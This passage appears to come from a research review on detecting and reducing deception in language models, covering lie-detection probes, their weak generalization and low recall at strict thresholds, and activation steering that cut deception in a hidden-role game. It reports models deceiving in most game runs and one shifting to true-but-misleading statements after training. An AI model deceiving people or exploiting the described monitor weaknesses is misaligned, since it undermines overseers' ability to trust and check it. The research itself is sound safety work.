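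However, games are only one of the 28 kinds of data in the training set, and a cap on the size of each kind limits them to about 5% of the examples. The main results come from probes trained on all the data together, so they don't show how well a probe trained only on games would do. The probes are also not meant to catch true but misleading statements, which He and colleagues' model switched to after training.

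A detector trained on too few kinds of lie may learn features specific to those kinds rather than features common to lying. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer whether they had lied in a conversation. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. They also note that a model playing a character may not represent what it says as a lie. That would make role-play, and so most hidden-role games, an uncertain source of examples of lying.

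A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many false statements when false alarms are kept rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents using tools had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the runs with false statements when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

Changing a model's activations gives more direct evidence than reading them. Casey and colleagues took a pattern of activity that other researchers had associated with honesty and added it to Qwen3.6-27B during Four Bridges. Deception fell from 86% of runs to none. A version of the model with honesty training from another project deceived in 6% of runs. Both the pattern and the training came from outside Four Bridges, so deception in the game probably shares something with dishonesty elsewhere. But the steered agent also got a food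 room to itself in only 27% of runs, down from 80%. This was probably because it warned the others, though Casey and colleagues can't rule out that steering made it a worse player.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports whether models that do better in whodunit or hidden-role games are also more honest, better at questioning people or better at teamwork in practical tasks. The AI-LieDar test run by He and colleagues comes closest, but it follows one model through training instead of comparing many models.

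Such a study could score each model separately on detecting, questioning, sharing and concealing, and compare those scores with its performance on matching tasks outside games. For example, skill at questioning suspects might predict how well a model takes a patient's history. A model's propensity to deceive would need its own comparison, such as between how often it chooses to be a defector in LieCraft and how often it hides a fault from a customer.

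The researchers would also have to account for general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at both the game and practical tasks. If game scores and practical scores each correlated at 0.8 with general ability and were otherwise unrelated, they would still correlate at 0.64 with each other (0.8 × 0.8). With twelve models, as in LieCraft, any correlation below about 0.58 could easily be due to chance. A convincing study would therefore need many more models, or several versions of one model that differ mainly in how much they have trained on the game.
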